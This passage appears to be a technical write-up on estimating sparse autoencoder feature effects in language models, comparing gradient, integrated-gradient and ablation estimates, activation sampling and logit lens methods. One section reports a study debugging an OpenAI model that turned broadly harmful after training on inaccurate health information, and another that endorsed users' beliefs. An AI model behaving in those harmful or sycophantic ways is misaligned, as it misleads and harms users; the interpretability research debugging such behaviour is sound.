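In practice, one averages the slopes at a few points. For the edit from activation 8 to zero, the midpoints of four equal steps are at 7, 5, 3 and 1. The slopes there are 0.0067, 0.0474, 0.2689 and 0.7311, and their average is 0.2635. Multiplying this average by the activation change of 8 gives a predicted fall of 2.11.

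| Method | Cost for one feature at one token | Predicted fall at activation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 ablated forward run | 2.12 (exact) |
| Gradient | 1 backward pass, shared by all features | 0.02 |
| One second-order correction | 2 backward passes, the first shared | 0.10 |
| Second-order correction in four steps | 8 backward passes | 2.03 |
| Integrated gradients, four midpoints | 4 backward passes | 2.11 |

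The compute figures exclude the ordinary forward pass that every method needs. Multi-step methods also need a forward pass at each new point on the path.

Marks and colleagues used ten steps of integrated gradients and found that this greatly improved the estimates in the early layers where the plain gradient's estimates had been too low. They computed many features in parallel by sharing passes, which requires weakening all the features together, so each feature's slope comes from a model in which the others are weaker too. Zhang and Wang instead ran the method separately for each attention head. They estimated that ten steps take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

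Their comparisons on attention heads show how far each correction helps in real models. They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient | One second-order correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
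| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

Both of the more compute-intensive methods removed most of the error on GPT-2. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, because the edits were too large for one step. The error on the factual task stayed at about 40% with every method, so a more elaborate estimate may still need to be checked against ablation.

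One GPT-2 attention head resembles the invented example. The gradient estimate of its effect was 0.174, less than a quarter of the true value of 0.765. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, and the reliability score was 1.32. According to Zhang and Wang, the gradient tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large activations in this way.

Most of the error arises in the layers after the edit. Zhang and Wang place AtP*, an earlier refinement from 2024, in a group of methods that account only for the curvature at the component itself. They found that the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Ablating a sparse autoencoder feature subtracts a fixed direction directly from h, so there is no local curvature to correct, and everything nonlinear happens afterwards.

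### Tests on sparse autoencoder features

Zhang and Wang tested features at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small, using 50 prompts from a single task. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives a drink to someone, and the model should supply "John". Across about 2,500 features per layer, the gradient estimates had correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 with the true effects. The second-order correction cut the average error by 81.5% at layer 5 and 85.5% at layer 9.

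These are excellent results, but they cover one task in one small model. The researchers included every feature with an effect above 0.00000001, so most of the estimates may be of negligible effects. If so, the average error is a poor guide to the error on the few features that matter. The correlation depends more on those features, but it isn't affected by an error in scale that all the estimates share. If every estimate were half the true size, the correlation would still be 1. The edit on this task also replaces each activation with its value after swapping the names, which is usually a smaller change than removing the feature if it is active in both versions.

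Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, test ablation more directly, using GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, completing word patterns and doing arithmetic. They removed one feature at a time from every token except the first and kept the error term. M was the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. Their main single-feature analysis compares predictions with the results of more than 43,000 ablations.

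| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign | Correlation of gradient with true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The probe is a linear regression that predicts the output from h at the prompt's last token, measured along the feature's decoder direction. If the feature is inactive at that token, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as the wrong sign. This scoring explains how the probe can do worse than chance, and it makes the gap between the methods look larger than it would if both always predicted a change. It does not affect the gradient's results. The gradient nearly always predicts the direction of the effect, but it is much less reliable about the size on the two Gemma models.

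One example shows what the gradient adds to activation alone. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raises the probability to 0.353, while removing another raises it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter as large. The gradient predicted standardised changes of 0.012 and 0.224, and the measured changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The model was far from certain, so the output was not saturated.

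They also steered the models by adding and subtracting multiples of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of the prompt. For very small steps, the gradient matched the measured response almost exactly. For steps as large as the feature's maximum activation in their evaluation prompts, the gradient estimate was off by more than half its own value for 4% to 24% of the features that a statistical procedure had selected, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this was true of 65% to 74% of them.

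The gradient also ranked features less accurately at the higher steering strength. The feature with the largest gradient estimate had the largest steering response in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task when the steering strength equaled the maximum activation, but in only 5 when it was five times as large. Picking at random would succeed in about three.

Steering is a less demanding test of the gradient than ablation is. Guo and colleagues averaged the responses to steps in opposite directions, which cancels the curvature term. In the invented example with activation 1, the gradient underestimates the effect of complete removal by 10%, but it differs by only 2% from the average response to adding and subtracting 1. Their maximum activations also came from 1,755 short prompts. A scan of several million tokens will usually find stronger activations, so removing a feature at the peak of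 a stored example can be a larger edit than their step of one maximum activation.

Two other studies used gradient estimates to choose features and then intervened on them. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GradSAE in *Beyond Input Activations*. The method multiplies each feature's activation by its slope and averages the products over the input. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B Instruct on reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. Masking the ten features with the highest average activation left 91.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 51.2% for the ten that GradSAE ranked highest. When they masked only the top feature from each ranking, the figures were 94.8% and 80.5%.

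This is good evidence that activation strength alone is a poor guide to influence, but it concerns only ranking. A method can pick the right ten features while misjudging the size of every effect, and masking ten features together does not measure each one's contribution.

The second study addressed unwanted behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, examined an OpenAI model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become harmful more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of harmful and acceptable answers to the same prompts and calculated which features contributed more to the harmful ones. Their estimate was

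−(g · d)((h − h̄) · d)

where g is the gradient of the prediction loss and h̄ is the average of h over many prompts. The formula uses h measured along the decoder direction d in place of the feature's activation. It can be nonzero when the feature is off, and it can include the influence of other features with similar directions, so it approximates a somewhat different edit from the removal of one feature.

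They steered models with each of the 100 features that had the largest difference between harmful and acceptable answers. For comparison, they used the 100 features whose activations differed most between the harmful model and a harmless one. The first group contained more features that could increase or reduce the harmful behaviour, and its average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, which used 148 pairs of answers and a model that endorsed users' beliefs in an undesirable way.

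The same feature came first in both cases. From its top-activating examples, GPT-5 described it as responding to long political arguments and emotional public commentary. Steering with the feature produced text that GPT-5 described as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". When the researchers used it to steer a separate model that had shown no harmful behaviour, such behaviour rose by 53%. The examples hinted reasonably well at the feature's tone, but would hardly lead a reader to expect so large an effect.

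Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend calculating these estimates on text the model has written, because the aim is to find what caused the model's own answer. Stored examples usually come from a corpus, so a gradient on one can estimate how the feature affects the model's prediction of the next word in someone else's text. That effect may differ from the feature's effect when the model is writing.

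### Why the tests look better than the invented example

The gradient can fail in the invented example and still do well in the tests, partly because the tests measure different things. At activation 8, the gradient correctly predicts that the log-probability will fall, so it would pass the sign test even though the size it predicts is wrong by a factor of 100. Correlation is a stricter test, and on the Gemma models the correlations are much lower than the sign agreement would lead one to expect.

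The tests also contain many easier cases. A feature usually supplies a small part of h, and for a small enough edit almost any smooth function is close to linear. Guo and colleagues checked this on sets of features by shrinking their edits. In all four models the error fell roughly with the square of the edit's size. They chose their prompts to represent tasks, whereas stored passages show a feature at its strongest.

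For a stored set, it therefore makes sense to ablate the feature at the peaks, where gradients are most likely to be inaccurate and twenty passages require only twenty ablated runs. Gradients are better suited to the weaker activations around each peak, which are more numerous and involve smaller edits. Comparing both methods at the peaks also shows how far off the gradient is for this feature. Zhang and Wang's Guided-AP, a related method, learns the gradient's systematic errors from a few exact measurements and uses them to correct the remaining estimates. But a correction learned only from peaks may be wrong for weak activations, where the flattening that causes the error at a peak may be absent.

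## From the strongest examples to all the text a feature fires on

An analyst who has ablation effects only at the stored peaks has to extrapolate to weaker activations to estimate the feature's mean effect when active. The collection omits most of these weaker activations, and the result depends on how the effect changes as the activation falls.

### Scaling by activation

The simplest correction divides each measured effect by the activation at that token. The average of these ratios is an effect per unit of activation, which the analyst then multiplies by the feature's mean activation:

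mean effect when active ≈ (average of Δ/a over the stored peaks) × (mean activation when active)

As before, multiplying by the firing rate then gives the mean effect over all tokens.

This estimate depends on three conditions. Within a passage, the effect must be proportional to the activation, so that a feature half as active has half the effect. The effect per unit of activation must be the same in passages where the feature fires weakly as in passages where it fires strongly. The analyst must know the feature's firing rate and mean activation in the corpus that the average is meant to describe.

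Even if a feature's effect is proportional to its activation within each passage, the slope can differ between passages. For example, a model might respond to a density feature three times as strongly per unit of activation in physics textbooks, where the feature is strong, as in news reports, where it is weak. An estimate scaled from the textbook passages would then be too high for the news reports.

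Using the average effect unscaled also means assuming that the feature has the same effect whenever it is on, however weakly.

### Three features with identical stored data

This choice can change the estimate a lot, as an invented example shows. A feature has activation 1 on 90% of the tokens where it fires, activation 4 on 9% and activation 10 on 1%. The stored set contains only tokens with activation 10, and removing the feature from those tokens lowers the log-probability of the next token by 0.5.

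The mean activation when active is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.36. The effect per unit at the peaks is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, so the scaled estimate is 0.05 × 1.36 = 0.068. The unscaled estimate is 0.5. Whether either is right depends on the effects at activations 1 and 4:

| How the effect depends on activation | Fall at 1 | Fall at 4 | Fall at 10 | True mean when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
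| Proportional | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.068 |
| Saturating | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Only at the top | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

All three features have the same stored passages, ablation results and activation histogram, but their true mean effects differ by a factor of up to 82. The unscaled estimate is about 7 times too high for the proportional feature, 1.2 times too high for the saturating one and 100 times too high for the one that has an effect only near its highest activations. The scaled estimate is exact for the proportional feature, 6 times too low for the saturating one and nearly 14 times too high for the last.

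Each of these curves could occur in a real model. The flattening of the output that makes gradients unreliable at large activations also makes effects saturate. A neuron in a later layer that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold could produce an effect only at the feature's highest activations.

Strict proportionality is more than the scaled estimate needs. The following holds for any curve:

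mean effect when active = (mean activation when active) × (activation-weighted average of Δ/a)

The weighted average counts a token with activation 4 four times as heavily as a token with activation 1. The scaled estimate is correct whenever the effect per unit at the peaks equals this weighted average. For the saturating feature, the weighted average is 0.30 per unit, compared with 0.05 at the peaks. Tokens with activation 10 carry only 7% of the total weight, so the peaks have little influence on the figure the analyst wants to estimate.

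### When the slope varies with the activation

Guo and colleagues derive a formula that separates the effect of an average activation from the effect of strong activations occurring in particularly sensitive contexts. Averaged over many contexts, with an edit at one token, the gradient estimate becomes

mean of Δ̂ = −(mean activation × mean slope) − covariance of activation and slope

The covariance is positive when the output tends to be more sensitive to the feature where the feature is stronger, and negative in the opposite case. If the edit covers several tokens, each token contributes two terms to the sum. Replacing the activation with a fixed mean instead of zero doesn't change the covariance, because subtracting a constant from the activation doesn't affect how the activation varies with the slope.

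For a single edited token, the relative size of the two terms is

|covariance term| / |mean-activation term| = |r| × (spread of activation) × (spread of slope)

where r is the correlation between activation and slope, and each spread is a standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. Rare firing makes the spread of the activation very large, because nearly every value is zero and the mean is tiny. If the feature in the invented example fired on 0.216% of tokens, like the density feature described earlier, its activation would have a spread of about 29 over the whole corpus. With a slope spread of 1, a correlation of only 0.035 would make the two terms equal.

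The mean slope over a corpus mostly reflects tokens where the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on one token in 500, with a slope of 0.02 there and zero everywhere else. The gradient predicts a mean fall of 10 × 0.02 / 500 = 0.0004 over all tokens. Multiplying the mean activation, 0.02, by the mean slope, 0.00004, gives only 0.0000008, and the covariance between activation and slope supplies the other 99.8%.

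Guo and colleagues estimated both terms for features that a statistical procedure had selected on their tasks, comparing only prompts with the same task, answer and length:

| Model | Feature–task pairs | Covariance term larger | Covariance reverses the sign | Median share of covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 39% | 18% | 38% |
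| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 17% | 4% | 27% |

The share in the last column is the size of the covariance term divided by the combined size of both terms. Some of these figures probably reflect noise, since the covariance differed significantly from zero in only 115 of the 743 testable pairs. The averages also include prompts in which the feature was off, so the covariance partly reflects the difference between on and off, while an analyst extrapolating from stored peaks is concerned with the difference between weak and strong activations.

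Another of their results is a more direct test of the assumption of equal slopes. They predicted each ablation effect from the prompt's own slope, and then again from the average slope of the other prompts in its group. Using the average slope raised the mean absolute error from 0.026 to 0.054 on GPT-2 and from 0.009 to 0.032 on Llama-3.1-8B. The increase was smaller on the two Gemma models, from 0.097 to 0.115 and from 0.082 to 0.091, but the predictions from each prompt's own slope were already much worse there. The prompts in a group are far more alike than a stored passage and an arbitrary passage in which the feature fires weakly, so using slopes from a stored set is likely to increase the error by more than this.

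An analyst who has only peaks doesn't know the mean slope either. The same split works for exact ablation effects if the slope is the effect per unit of activation and the averages cover only active tokens. For the saturating feature, the mean effect per unit is 0.372. Multiplying it by the mean activation of 1.36 gives 0.506, and a covariance of −0.096 brings this down to the true effect of 0.41. Most of the scaled estimate's error comes from using the effect per unit at the peak, 0.05, instead of the mean of 0.372. For the feature that matters only at the top, the covariance accounts for 86% of the true effect.

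### What happens at weaker activations

Most evidence about weak activations concerns the text in which they occur. Bricken and colleagues checked their Arabic-script feature against an automatic test for Arabic text. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active, so someone who read only the top examples would miss that most of the weakest activations fall on tokens that fail the test.

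Their feature for DNA sequences follows a similar pattern. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA, while many weaker activations failed the automatic test. Some of those failures occurred because the test misses DNA strings that contain spaces or punctuation.

Bricken and colleagues also weight the histogram by activation, which shows that most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. If effects are proportional to activation, as they nearly are in a one-layer model, most of the feature's effect comes from Arabic text too. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues argue by continuity that effects must grow with activation when activations are small enough. That argument applies to changing the activation in one fixed context. It doesn't establish how small the activations must be or whether effects grow at the same rate in other contexts.

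The ablations shown go down only to about half strength. Most of the tokens are non-Arabic only at much lower strengths, so these results do not show what the feature does there.

The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but argues against identifying a feature with its highest-activating examples. It describes Anthropic's features as "leaky" at lower levels, where they sometimes activate weakly on irrelevant text and sometimes on relevant text where one would expect a strong response.

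These two kinds of leakage could push the average effect in opposite directions. On irrelevant text, the next word probably has little to do with the bridge, so removing the feature may barely change that word's log-probability. A feature with many such activations would resemble the one that matters only at its strongest activations. On relevant text, a weak activation might contribute nearly as much as a strong one, as in the saturating case. This is an inference from the text, since the plots show what activates the feature and do not measure its effects.

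Better evidence would be a curve of ablation effect against natural activation, measured for many features over each feature's full range of activations. None of the studies described so far provides one. Guo and colleagues come closest with their steering experiments, but they changed the activation artificially within fixed prompts.

An analyst who can rerun the model can also weaken the feature in a stored passage instead of removing it, reducing its activation from 10 to 1 by subtracting 9 times the decoder direction. In the invented example, this would lower the log-probability by 0.45 for the proportional feature, 0.1 for the saturating one and 0.5 for the one that matters only at the top. Twenty extra runs would distinguish three cases that full ablation cannot. The comparison assumes that a strong passage with the feature turned down behaves like a passage in which the feature is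 naturally weak. This is doubtful when weak activations fall on different kinds of text from strong ones, as they do for the Arabic feature.

### Firing rate and importance

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested whether frequently active features are also the important ones, using 20 autoencoders of four types. They scored each feature by the size of its gradient estimate, averaged over prompts. In their main experiments, a feature counts as causal if its score is in the top 2% for a reference autoencoder.

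Across all 20 autoencoders, the rank correlation between firing rate and being causal was 0.24. Sarkar and Deka had set 0.70 as the threshold for success before running the test. In three of the four types of autoencoder, the correlation was negative, from −0.70 to −0.10, so features that fired rarely were more likely to be causal. In the fourth type, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token, the correlation was 0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the selection rule, which ties how often a feature is active to how strong its activations are.

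The negative correlations are striking because the score is an average over prompts, so every prompt in which a feature doesn't fire adds a zero and lowers a rare feature's score. A rare feature that still reaches the top group must have large effects when it fires. An analyst therefore can't infer a feature's effect when active from its firing rate alone, and even the direction of the relationship depends on the type of autoencoder.

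The scores had a rank correlation of 0.838 with exact activation patching, which replaces a feature's activation with its value from another run, but only 0.36 with zero-ablation. So the correlations with firing rate might have been different if Sarkar and Deka had defined the causal group by ablation.

They also compared autoencoders of different sizes, from 16,384 to about 1 million features, for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. From the smallest to the largest, the number of features that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, while the number of causal features grew only 4.35-fold. This suggests that many of the additional features fire without much effect, but the result depends on the threshold for counting a feature as causal. With a threshold one-tenth as high, the number of causal features grew 21-fold.

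### Few independent passages, all from one corpus

Sampling error adds to the problem of selecting passages by activation. Web text contains many copies of the same licence, news story or navigation menu, so a passage that strongly activates a feature may enter the stored set several times in slightly different versions. Twenty stored passages may therefore provide fewer than twenty independent measurements.

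Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this kind of overlap. They collected fifteen activating passages for each feature and looked for pairs that shared an identical run of tokens ending at the activating token. The run was at least two tokens long in 18.0% of pairs and at least five in 3.7%. At the same rate, about seven of the 190 pairs in a set of twenty passages would share at least five tokens. Short overlaps are often harmless, since a feature for a particular phrase has to fire on that phrase. They are a problem when the surrounding text and the next word also match, because the second ablation then adds almost no information.

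Near-duplicate passages can make the standard error look much smaller than it is. Suppose the twenty effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the passages are independent, the standard error of the average effect is 0.3 / √20 = 0.067. If they are four texts with five near-identical copies each, it is 0.3 / √4 = 0.15. Removing near-duplicates before running the ablations avoids this underestimate and saves computation.

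Even twenty independent passages usually come from a single corpus. Neuronpedia has a page for a GPT-2 feature whose automatic explanation is "words related to the Arabic language". The page is based on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens (about 3.1 million tokens in total) from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In a corpus of language textbooks, the feature would probably fire more often, in different sentences and before different next words. The firing rate, the mean activation and the effect per unit could all change, so correcting only the firing rate would not convert the estimate from one corpus to the other.

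In a test by Sarkar and Deka, the choice of text strongly affected which features scored highly. Marks and colleagues had identified 56 features in Pythia-70M that help the model make verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka scored features on prompts written for this task, 55 of the 56 were among the top 5%. When they averaged over general text from the Pile instead, their method recovered only 4% of the 56.

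### Sampling the whole range of activations

The best remedy is for a collection to keep some weaker examples together with a histogram of activation values. The analyst ablates the feature in a few passages from each activation band, averages the effects within each band, and weights each average by that band's share of the active tokens:

mean effect when active = (share of band 1 × mean effect in band 1) + (share of band 2 × mean effect in band 2) + …

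In the invented example, one ablation from each of the three bands gives all three true means exactly. Real effects vary within a band, so estimating them requires several passages from each band.

Each band's share of the active tokens matters as much as the extra passages. Without the shares, an analyst might weight the three bands equally and get means of 0.25 for the proportional feature, 0.47 for the saturating one and 0.17 for the one that has an effect only at its strongest activations. The true means are 0.068, 0.41 and 0.005. The estimates are too high because equal weighting gives the rarest activations a third of the weight, although they make up only 1% of the active tokens.

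These additions take little storage. Another twenty passages per feature would double a twenty-passage set, and a 50-bar histogram for each of 65,536 features would add about 13 megabytes, at four bytes per bar. The publisher already computes the necessary activations during the scan that finds the top examples.

A simpler option is to keep a random sample of the tokens on which the feature is active. The plain average of their ablation effects estimates the mean effect when the feature is active, without a histogram or any assumption about the curve. But the sample can miss rare, important activations. In the invented example, twenty random active tokens have only an 18% chance of including any with activation 10.

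One can also sample tokens with probability proportional to their activation. Tian and colleagues use this kind of sampling for five of their fifteen passages and top examples for the other ten. They wanted to show a language model what activates the feature, but such samples can also be used to estimate the feature's effect. To do this, one divides the effect at each token by the activation there, averages the results and multiplies by the feature's mean activation when active. This estimates the activation-weighted average described earlier, so it is correct for any curve. In the invented example, twenty tokens drawn this way have a 78% chance of including at least one with activation 10.

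The more precise method depends on the curve:

| How the effect depends on activation | True mean when active | Standard error, 20 random active tokens | Standard error, 20 activation-weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.068 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Saturating | 0.41 | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| Only at the top | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

These figures follow from the invented distribution and assume that tokens with equal activation have equal effects. Activation-weighted sampling works best when strong activations account for much of the total effect. Random sampling works better for the saturating feature, where weak and strong activations have similar effects. An analyst who doesn't know the curve can sample some tokens with each method and check whether the two estimates agree. Both averages should exclude the top examples, because they were chosen by a different rule.

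### Generated passages

If a collection has no weaker examples, a language model can write new passages to test the feature on. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a feature's fifteen passages, asked it for ten similar ones and checked how often the feature fired on them. Generated passages can provide more varied contexts than a stored set full of near-duplicates, but these were somewhat repetitive. In 27.9% of pairs, both the activating token and the token before it matched, compared with 18.0% of pairs from the corpus.

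Features do not always fire on text that resembles their real examples. Among 1,347 features of a large Gemma-2-2B autoencoder that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the passages a language model generated for them, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Poor writing by the language model does not seem to be the reason, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

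An analyst therefore can't estimate a feature's firing rate from how common its apparent topic is. If 1% of a corpus is about watermelons and a watermelon feature fires on only a fifth of that text, using the topic's frequency as the firing rate would make the estimated mean effect over all tokens five times too high. The results apply to features that are relatively easy to study this way. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled had at least fifteen activating passages in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those passages after they were shortened.

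Some methods generate text meant to activate a feature more strongly than any passage in the corpus. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to take a direction inside another model and write text that produces matching activity in that other model. With eight texts per feature, the method activated 89% of the autoencoder features held out from training. For 30% of the features, it exceeded the highest activation in the corpus. It never activated 6.5% of them, and its texts were less diverse than passages from a corpus.

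Text of this kind extends the measured curve to higher activations, which helps predict what happens when someone steers the model by strengthening a feature. It is a poor basis for an average, because it is selected for strong activation even more heavily than the stored set is. Whatever the generation method, generated passages also can't be used to measure how often each activation level occurs in real text. If a histogram shows that 90% of active tokens have activation near 1, generated passages that reach this level can help estimate the effect there, but the 90% has to come from the histogram. Their effects may also differ from those in real text at the same activation.

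### Giving a range instead of a single number

An analyst who has only the strongest examples and a histogram of activations can justify a range better than a single estimate. Suppose that removing the feature never raises M, and that it lowers M no more at weaker activations than at stronger ones. In the invented example, the effects at activations 1 and 4 then lie between 0 and 0.5. The mean effect when the feature is active is between 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, if weaker activations have no effect, and 0.5, if all activations have the same effect.

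A stronger assumption narrows this range. If the effect per unit of activation also never rises as the feature gets stronger, as saturation implies, the effect at each weaker activation is at least as large as proportional scaling gives. The scaled estimate is then a lower limit, which rises from 0.005 to 0.068. If the effect per unit instead never falls, as when effects grow faster than activation, the scaled estimate is an upper limit, which drops from 0.5 to 0.068.

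One more measurement narrows the range for the average effect most when it is taken at the activation level that accounts for the most tokens. Measuring a single passage with a typical weak activation can therefore improve the estimate more than measuring any number of additional top-activating examples. For the proportional feature, measuring the effect at activation 4 would narrow the range from 0.005–0.5 to 0.023–0.203, and measuring it at activation 1 would narrow it to 0.055–0.095. For the saturating feature, a measurement at activation 4 would leave a range of 0.05–0.5, and one at activation 1 would leave 0.401–0.41.

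These limits don't include sampling error in the measured effects, so in practice the range should be wider. They also hold only if the effect has the same sign at every activation strength. If removing the feature lowered M at the peaks but raised it slightly at activation 1, the true mean effect could be below zero and outside every range given here.

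## Reading the effect from the model's weights

An analyst who has the model's weights but can't run the model can still calculate part of a feature's effect by multiplying vectors, then scale the result by the activations in the stored examples.

### The logit lens

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector by the output matrix, which holds one vector uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. If a feature's contribution aᵢdᵢ reached the end of the model unchanged, removing it would alter the logit of t by

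predicted change = −aᵢ(uₜ · dᵢ)

The dot product uₜ · dᵢ is the token's logit lens score, and it depends only on the weights. The activation aᵢ comes from the stored passage.

Suppose a feature has scores of 1.0 for "density", 0.3 for "mass" and −0.4 for "the", and an activation of 5 at a stored peak. Removing the feature there should lower the logit of "density" by 5 and that of "mass" by 1.5, and raise that of "the" by 2. The logit difference between "density" and "mass" falls by 3.5, so the ratio of their probabilities falls by a factor of about 33.

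This calculation leaves out the final normalization. Before multiplying by the output matrix, most models divide the final vector by its root-mean-square, which measures the typical size of its entries. If that value is 4 at this token, each predicted change shrinks to a quarter, and "density" becomes only 2.4 times less likely relative to "mass". The order of the tokens stays the same, but the sizes depend on a divisor that varies with the text and that nobody can calculate from the weights. Storing the divisor beside each activation would take about two bytes per token and remove most of this error. (The normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which the analyst can build into the output matrix.)

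Published scores can be on a different scale. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, apply the final normalization to the decoder direction alone, as if the feature were the model's whole vector. A direction of length 1 with 2,304 coordinates has a root-mean-square of 1/48, so normalizing it multiplies every score by 48. Multiplying the result by the activation of 5 would give a predicted fall of 240 for "density". These scores can be used to identify a feature's top tokens, but not to predict the size of its effect.

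### What later layers change

The logit lens leaves out the vectors that later attention layers and MLPs add in response to the feature. If a later MLP in the example responds by lowering "density" by 3, removing the feature also removes that response, so the net fall before normalization is 2 instead of 5. Gradient estimates include such responses, at least for small edits. The logit lens's potential error is greater for early features because more layers follow them. In Gemma-2-9B, 36 layers follow layer 5 and one follows layer 40.

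Liu and Deng measured how often the logit lens gives a readable result at each depth. They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the vectors the model uses for them, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers pass this test, but more than half in the last layer do. The pattern reversed when they multiplied each feature's encoder direction by the model's input vectors for tokens. Many early features detect incoming tokens, which their logit lens scores don't show.

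In the Gemma 2 models, the share of semantic features is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the end. These models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. An early feature that activates on a word can therefore have a coherent list of top tokens without making the model any more likely to output them.

Liu and Deng also tested the logit lens by ablating features on their top-activating passages. For up to 100 semantic features per layer, they took the Neuronpedia passage that activated the feature most strongly, cut it off at the token where the activation peaked, and removed the feature at that token. They then measured how much the logit of the feature's top-scoring token changed. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length.

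| Model and layer | Median logit change, semantic feature | Median logit change, comparison feature | Pairs in which the semantic feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

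For features with a coherent token list, the top token is usually one that the feature affects, even at layer 5. The test is weaker evidence of the direction or size of the effect. Liu and Deng recorded absolute changes, so a logit that rose when it should have fallen counted as a success, and they did not compare the changes with those the logit lens predicts. The comparison also favours the semantic features, which were measured where their activations peaked. The comparison features were matched on the length of their decoder directions but not on activation, so they may have been much weaker at those positions.

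A feature can also affect the output by changing where the model's attention goes. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token attends to earlier ones. They selected features that, as queries, concentrate attention on a few targets, and removed them where they were most active. The median change in attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for comparison features, depending on the layer and model. The logit lens can't detect this effect, because the change in output depends on what the attention layer retrieves from other tokens.

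Some newer lenses are designed to account for the later layers. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes fitted lenses, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which use a corpus to estimate how to transform an intermediate vector before decoding it. The choice of corpus can affect which tokens they predict. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) extends the logit lens to effects that pass through later parts of the model, and reports coherent token lists for features that had none under the ordinary lens. According to slides by Lee, the method uses a product of Jacobians, matrices of slopes that show how a layer's output changes with its input. In a nonlinear model these slopes depend on the text, so calculating them normally requires running the model on some text.

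### High scores for unlikely tokens

The top tokens can be misleading even when no layers come after the feature. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer model without normalization. They described its MLP with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. In this setup, the logit lens gives a feature's exact effect on the logits. Yet one feature that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, has its largest scores on tokens in Arabic script.

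A feature can have a high logit-lens score for a token and still have little effect, because even a large change to the logit of a very unlikely token hardly changes the model's predictions. For example, raising the logit of a token with probability 0.00001 by 3 increases its probability to only 0.0002. The logit lens would rank that token above one whose logit rises by 0.5, even if the second token's probability goes from 0.30 to 0.41.

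Turner and colleagues therefore measure a weight's effectiveness, which approximates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. For the weight w from feature i to token t, it is

effectiveness = ½w² × mean of aᵢ²pₜ(1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to t. The mean covers about 537 million tokens of text. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script tokens down the French feature's list, though some harmful weights remained near the top. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the raw scores already gave sensible tokens.

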